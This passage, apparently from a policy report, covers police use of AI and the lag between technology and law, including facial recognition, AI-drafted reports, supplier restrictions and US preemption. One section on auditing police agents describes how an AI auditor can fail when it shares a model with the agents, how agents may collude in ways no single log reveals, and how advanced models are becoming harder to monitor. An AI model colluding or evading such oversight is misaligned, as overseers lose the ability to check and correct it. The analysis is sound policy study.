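Putting the choice in software has some merit. An officer's leniency may depend on the driver's race or manners, while a written rule treats every driver alike, and voters can read it and object. If a government published its ticketing rules and let elected representatives approve them, automated enforcement could be fairer than enforcement by officers.

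In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, some of the same researchers (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) later noted that machines could already detect some offences, identify the offender and impose the penalty with no human involved. They proposed that whenever a government automates one of these steps, it should preserve or add inefficiency in another. Queensland's cameras for detecting drivers on their phones roughly fit this idea, since software finds the drivers but an officer must approve each fine.

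Inefficient enforcement is a crude form of leniency because it spares whoever happens not to be caught. Parliament could instead write leniency into law, for example by fining only drivers who stay well over the limit for more than ten seconds. But no list of exceptions will cover every case, such as a driver rushing an injured child to hospital, so someone should still be able to cancel a ticket.

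Perfect enforcement would be more dangerous when people have good reason to resist a law. Kolt warns that it could crush civil disobedience and punish people before they could challenge a law in court. If police fined everyone at a banned march within minutes, fewer people would go to the next one.

### AI that audits police AI

People can't read everything a large number of police agents do, and the experiments on human review suggest they would miss many errors if they tried. One answer is to have other AI systems check the agents. Developers have used AI to test the safety of other AI for several years, and Kolt suggests using it to test whether agents obey the law.

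Suppose that a force's agents take 100,000 actions a month, of which 100 are unlawful. An AI auditor catches 90% of the unlawful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

90 correct flags + 999 false flags = 1,089 flags

Only about one flag in 12 is correct, but a human team can review 1,089 cases far more easily than 100,000. The auditor misses ten unlawful actions, and the team would need to check a random sample of unflagged actions to estimate how often this happens.

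The 90% figure depends on the auditor making different mistakes from the agents. If both run on the same model, the auditor may misread the law in the same way and approve everything. A force could reduce this risk by buying the auditor from a different company and planting known violations to see whether it finds them. It should also compare the agents' logs with evidence from other sources, such as body-camera recordings and dispatch records.

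Checking each agent separately may not be enough. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that criminologists should study how AI agents behave together, because their interactions can produce harmful behaviour that nobody programmed. Pricing software, for example, has already been involved in collusion scandals. In a police force, one agent might raise a person's risk score because another had opened an inquiry, and the second might then treat the higher score as new evidence. An auditor who checked each agent's log separately might find both steps reasonable.

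Auditing may also get harder as AI improves. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are increasingly difficult to oversee.

Someone also has to act on what the auditor finds. A police chief who receives the only copy of a damaging report can ignore it, so an inspectorate or court should receive it too. The auditor can't discipline anyone, so an outside body would need the power to switch the agents off.

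### Suppliers that forbid police uses

AI companies can restrict police through their terms of use without waiting for a new law. In 2024 Microsoft barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Semafor, a news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because its terms forbid domestic surveillance. White House officials complained that the company's rules were vague and that it might be enforcing them for political reasons.

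A larger dispute followed in February 2026, when the US Defense Department insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company sued in March.

The dispute was about the military, but it also shows a limit of law-following AI in policing. American agencies can legally buy some records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. An agent whose only constraint was the law might build such profiles if asked. Anthropic argued that this surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI, while the government held that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses to allow.

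An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what police may do, and Kolt warns that AI companies could direct agents to enforce or ignore laws to suit their business interests. But a company doesn't have to sell its product for every legal purpose.

Suppliers may also not know how customers use their products. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* and other outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft does not read its customers' files, so it depended on the journalists to alert it. A customer that loses one supplier can often move to another.

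Companies can also drop limits they set for themselves. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, a feature the company had earlier ruled out on its ethics board's advice.

Legislators could set the limits themselves and require every supplier to build them in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the law could require every model's constitution (the document a company writes to guide its behaviour) to begin with a section that overrides the rest. Kolt suggests that this section could require the model to obey the law. When he was writing, obeying the law was not among the "hard constraints" in Claude's constitution. A police force could not avoid such a rule by switching suppliers, but it could download a model that its developer has published for anyone to modify, and remove the restriction by retraining it.

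## Why the law came later than the machines

AI companies' terms of use have mattered to policing partly because legislators often had no rules in place. London's police have used live facial recognition for more than ten years without a law written for it. But Utah regulated AI-written police reports about a year after the tools that write them came on the market, so the speed of the technology can't be the only reason laws come late.

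### How long the law took

The table uses the earliest dates from the cases discussed so far. It counts laws and court settlements that deal with a particular technology, but not general laws on arrest, privacy and evidence, which applied throughout. The delay runs from first use to the first such law or settlement, or to December 2026 if there is none.

| Technology and place | First police use | First known harm | First specific law or binding rule | Delay |
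|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search on stored pictures, United States | Before 2019 | February 2019, a wrongful arrest | 2024, Detroit settlement limiting arrests (some cities had already banned police use) | More than five years |
| Live facial recognition, London | August 2016 | 2018, wrong stops in Stratford | None yet | More than ten years so far |
| Live facial recognition, Prague airport | 2018 | Not known | February 2025, EU ban with exceptions | About seven years |
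| AI-drafted reports, United States | By 2024 | 2024, a report naming an officer who was not there | May 2025, Utah | About a year |
| General chatbot, West Midlands | September 2025 | October 2025, the invented football match | None known | 15 months so far |
| AI personas, Arizona | 2023 | None known | None known | About three years so far |
| Robot carrying a bomb, Dallas | July 2016 | July 2016, a suspect killed | 2021, in California | About five years |
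| Armed police drones, United States | None known | None known | 2015, North Dakota | The law came first |

Police used most of these tools before anyone wrote rules for them. But the table can't show how often this happens, because these cases attracted attention when something went wrong or seemed likely to. Even if 90 of every 100 police technologies had suitable laws in time, a list drawn from the other ten would look much like this one.

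In some cases the rules came first. Queensland changed its law before its phone-detection cameras began issuing fines in 2021, because it needed the photographs to count as evidence. The US Department of Homeland Security had a rule against acting on a face match alone before its agents started using Mobile Fortify. Illinois says the department has since weakened its safeguards, so an early rule may not help much if the agency it binds can drop it.

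The dates are rough too, since police may have used a tool for years before anyone reported it. The table also gives equal weight to Utah's short disclosure law and the EU's bans. Police did not necessarily act illegally where the table lists no specific law.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is hard to regulate a technology at the right time. While the technology is new, a government could easily change how it develops but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are clear, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects often become evident only once people use it widely.

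The second half of the dilemma fits London well. In 2016 the Metropolitan Police could have given up live facial recognition after one trial and lost very little. By 2026 the cameras were a routine tool, and the government was paying for more vans. The police would now lose equipment and arrests they have come to expect if a strict law were passed.

The first half fits less well, because in all three cases people knew about the danger while it was still fairly easy to control. Fussey and Murray published their account of the wrong stops in 2019, before the Met began regular use in January 2020. Fargo's detectives could have read about several wrongful arrests from face searches before they looked for Angela Lipps. By September 2025, it was common knowledge that chatbots invent facts.

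Software can also stay easy to control for longer than a railway or a power station. Axon scheduled an option to save first drafts within two months of California's governor signing a law that required saving them.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge advised governments to keep their options open and make decisions they could correct later. He did not think they had to predict the future. He preferred systems made of many small units to a few large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure.

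A police force could follow this advice by signing short contracts, publishing the results of a trial before buying more, and keeping enough staff who can work without the software. A force that gets its cameras, evidence storage and report-writing software from one supplier may save money and training time, but it will find it harder to leave that supplier if one of the products turns out badly.

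### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, puts more of the blame on institutions. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argues that technology is speeding up while the law is, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures can deal with only a few issues each session and often wait for a crisis. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis for a rule to survive a court challenge. Courts follow old decisions, and a single case can take years.

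One result is that outdated laws stay in force. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists later found that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the law until 1996.

The police cases support Marchant's view of courts. Ed Bridges won in the Court of Appeal 32 months after police first scanned his face. Shaun Thompson waited 26 months after police stopped him for a High Court judgment. In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in general and says delay is already shaping outcomes.

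The record of legislatures is more mixed, and they can move faster than the pacing argument suggests when legislators want to act. California's report-writing bill became law within a single year, over the objections of a police association. The EU took about three years to agree on the AI Act, a long time in AI but not for a law covering so many industries and countries.

### Particular gaps in the law

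The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses objects to the idea of a race between law and technology because it treats the progress of both as measurable. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she argues that new technology causes four kinds of legal problem. Police AI provides an example of each.

| Problem | Example from policing |
|---|---|
| A new activity may need a law of its own | Scanning the faces of everyone in a crowd |
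| Nobody is sure how an old rule applies | British law regulates a "person" who covertly befriends a suspect, which may or may not cover an AI persona |
| An old rule covers too much or too little | Arizona's law against luring a minor may not apply if the "minor" is a chatbot |
| An old rule rests on an assumption that is no longer true | Speed limits date from a time when nobody could measure every second of a journey |

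Her approach is more useful than the pacing argument to someone drafting a law, because these problems need different solutions. A short amendment could extend Arizona's law to chatbots. Deciding when police may scan a crowd would take a much longer public debate, even if facial recognition stopped improving.

Legislators often try to avoid such gaps by writing laws that don't mention any particular technology. Bennett Moses thinks this can't work by itself, because no drafter can foresee every new use. She wants agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep adjusting the rules. California's report-writing law shows the difficulty, since it may not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot.

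### Whether general law is enough

Some writers think governments need few new laws for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the existing general principles of the common law are the most powerful tools for governing new technology. It says laws written for a single technology tend to protect established companies, discourage experiments and break easily when circumstances change. A commentary in Lawfare likewise warns that regulating too early does more damage than studying a technology for longer. Fairfield is more optimistic about lawmaking, and argues in *Runaway Technology* that law can keep up with technology.

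Courts and investigators have handled some police cases well under general law, without needing a law that mentions AI. The judge in Kentucky who let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit proceed relied on the Constitution's old protection against unreasonable arrest. Investigators in Birmingham are using ordinary standards of police conduct to examine the invented football match.

But these remedies mostly come after the damage. Lipps had spent months in jail before she could sue anyone. People also need evidence to use general law, and a company may have designed its product not to keep any. Axon discarded its AI drafts as long as no law required it to keep them. General law is a reasonable way to judge an arrest, but a specific law may be necessary to preserve the records a court needs.

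### When delay is a choice

Governments sometimes have time to legislate and choose not to. Parliament could have passed a law on live facial recognition at any point after the Met's first trial. The Home Office paid for more camera vans before its own bill had reached Parliament. The EU wrote duties for high-risk police systems, then postponed them by 16 months. In Utah, a bill requiring police to disclose their safeguards passed the state Senate unanimously but did not pass the House.

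Ministers may have had good reasons for some of the delay. In its 2020 Bridges ruling, the Court of Appeal did not say that Britain needed an act of Parliament, so it was reasonable to see first whether better police policies would work. Companies and police forces also needed time to prepare for the EU's testing rules. But more than six years passed between the ruling and the government's detailed plan.

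Police have little reason to ask for a law while they can get a tool without one. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) begins with New Orleans, where the public learned in 2018 that police had been using Palantir software to decide where to send officers. Palantir, a data company, had supplied it free since 2012, so the city council never had to vote on a contract.

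If police may use a tool until a law forbids it, they benefit when legislators do nothing, and critics have to find time and votes for a bill. If police need a law before they can start, they and their supporters have to make the case for one. The EU chose the second rule for live facial recognition. Italy's government then produced a decree with conditions, and Czech police switched off their system in Prague.

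### Public approval before purchase

Reformers have proposed many ways to stop the law from falling behind. Andrew Askland's introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) lists expiry dates for laws, compulsory reviews and independent institutions, among others. Several governments have since tried such measures on police technology.

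California's AB 481, which requires a public vote on military equipment, produced one of the clearest successes. It forced San Francisco's police to ask for permission to arm robots, which gave opponents time to change the supervisors' minds. A vote is less useful if officials don't know what they are approving. Pinal County's supervisors, for example, considered an agreement for AI personas that the agenda described as "innovative intelligence reporting".

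A city can also weaken its own rules. In 2019 San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition and required approval for other new surveillance tools. In March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance tool for a year before submitting a policy for it. Supporters wanted police to act faster against crime. The voters were entitled to make that choice, but police can easily come to depend on a tool within a year.

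New Orleans had a harder time enforcing its rules. In December 2020 its council banned facial recognition and predictive policing. In July 2022, amid concern about violent crime, it let police use face searches to investigate violent offences. From 2023 officers also received live alerts from a private network of cameras, which the ordinance appeared to forbid. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, and *The Washington Post* revealed them the following month.

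Approval laws therefore need someone to check what police do after the vote. They should also cover gifts, free trials and services run by private groups, since Palantir's software and the New Orleans camera network reached police without an ordinary purchase.

### Moratoria and expiry dates

In January 2020, California began a three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras, and San Diego shut down its facial recognition programme as a result. The moratorium expired at the start of 2023, and legislators did not replace it with permanent rules.

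A government power with an expiry date lapses unless lawmakers renew it. The US government used the Patriot Act, a law passed after the attacks of September 2001, to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The relevant section had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it several times before the public knew about the programme. Edward Snowden, a government contractor, leaked the details in 2013. When the section came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

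Expiry dates can therefore force a decision, but legislators need good information to make a useful one. For police AI, an expiry date would make more sense on the permission than on the ban. Parliament could, for example, authorise live facial recognition for five years and require an independent study of its accuracy and its effect on crime before any renewal. If the study was late, the power would lapse, so police would have a strong reason to cooperate with the researchers.

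This has drawbacks. A force might hesitate to train staff for a system it could lose in five years, and a useful power could lapse because of an unrelated political dispute. Parliament could reduce that risk by allowing one short extension.

### Regulators and registers

An existing regulator can act without waiting for a new law. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined police for using Clearview, and an objection from its Italian counterpart led Italy's interior ministry to suspend the system at Rome's Olimpico stadium. Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner can criticise police but can't stop them, which is partly why the government plans a stronger regulator.

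A regulator with the power to make rules could respond to a new product within months, for example by requiring suppliers to save AI drafts. Marchant's account of slow agencies suggests that this power alone wouldn't guarantee a quick response. Askland's introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues also repeats an older warning that agencies can come to serve the interests they regulate. A police technology regulator would need a budget and leadership independent of the department that pays for the technology.

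Registers are easier to set up but do less. Since 2020, New York City has required its police to publish policies on their surveillance tools. In 2022, the city's inspector general for the police found that many of these policies relied on vague, standard wording. A register also misses tools that staff use without permission. Handlogten found that the Washington State Patrol and Illinois State Police restrict such use, but only for their own employees.

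A register can still make other remedies work better. A council can't vote on a tool it has never heard of, and a defence lawyer is more likely to ask for AI records if she knows the department has the software. A unit of the New York attorney general's office has recommended a law that would make police agencies list their AI tools, publish a policy and disclose AI use in reports.

The best-supported approach is to require police to get permission before using an AI system and to give an outside body the power to check compliance. This would delay some good tools, and victims of crime could be among those harmed by the delay. Legislators could limit the delay by allowing small trials with a fixed end date and published results.

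### State and federal law in late 2026

The United States has no national law on police AI, and state laws differ widely. California and Utah regulate AI-written reports, while Texas has restricted how state and local agencies use AI for "social scoring" and for capturing biometric data, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?* The Texas Department of Public Safety uses an AI-powered surveillance tool.

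The Trump administration wants to override many state AI laws. Its executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The administration argues that 50 different sets of rules burden AI companies, especially new ones.

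The order asks for a proposal to Congress that would leave in place state laws on "State government procurement and use of AI". This exception should cover rules for state police, and probably for city police too, since cities get their powers from the states. But it applies only to the proposal, so the task force could in principle still challenge a police AI law, though it does not appear to have done so.

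The White House sent Congress its proposal in March 2026. It would override state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI but let states govern their own use of it, as DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The privacy organisation EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority.

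Congress has not passed a law to settle the matter. An attempt to add limits on state AI laws to the 2025 defence bill failed (SiliconANGLE, *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation*, 2026). A draft bill in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

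Federal pressure may still affect what states do. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado had already postponed the original law.

The leading bill in the House is now the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill would preserve state rules for organisations that use AI, which should include police departments. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that stricter state laws survive as well. Democrats will control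 the House from January 2027, which may help her proposal.

This bill could lead to disputes over police suppliers. If a state required Axon to report serious errors in its report-writing software, Axon might argue that the state can no longer impose such a duty on it as a developer. The state could probably avoid the problem by requiring police to buy only from companies that agree to report errors, because the bill also protects state procurement. None of these federal proposals appears to specify when police may arrest someone based on a face match, so Congress could settle the whole dispute over federal and state authority and still leave that question to the states.
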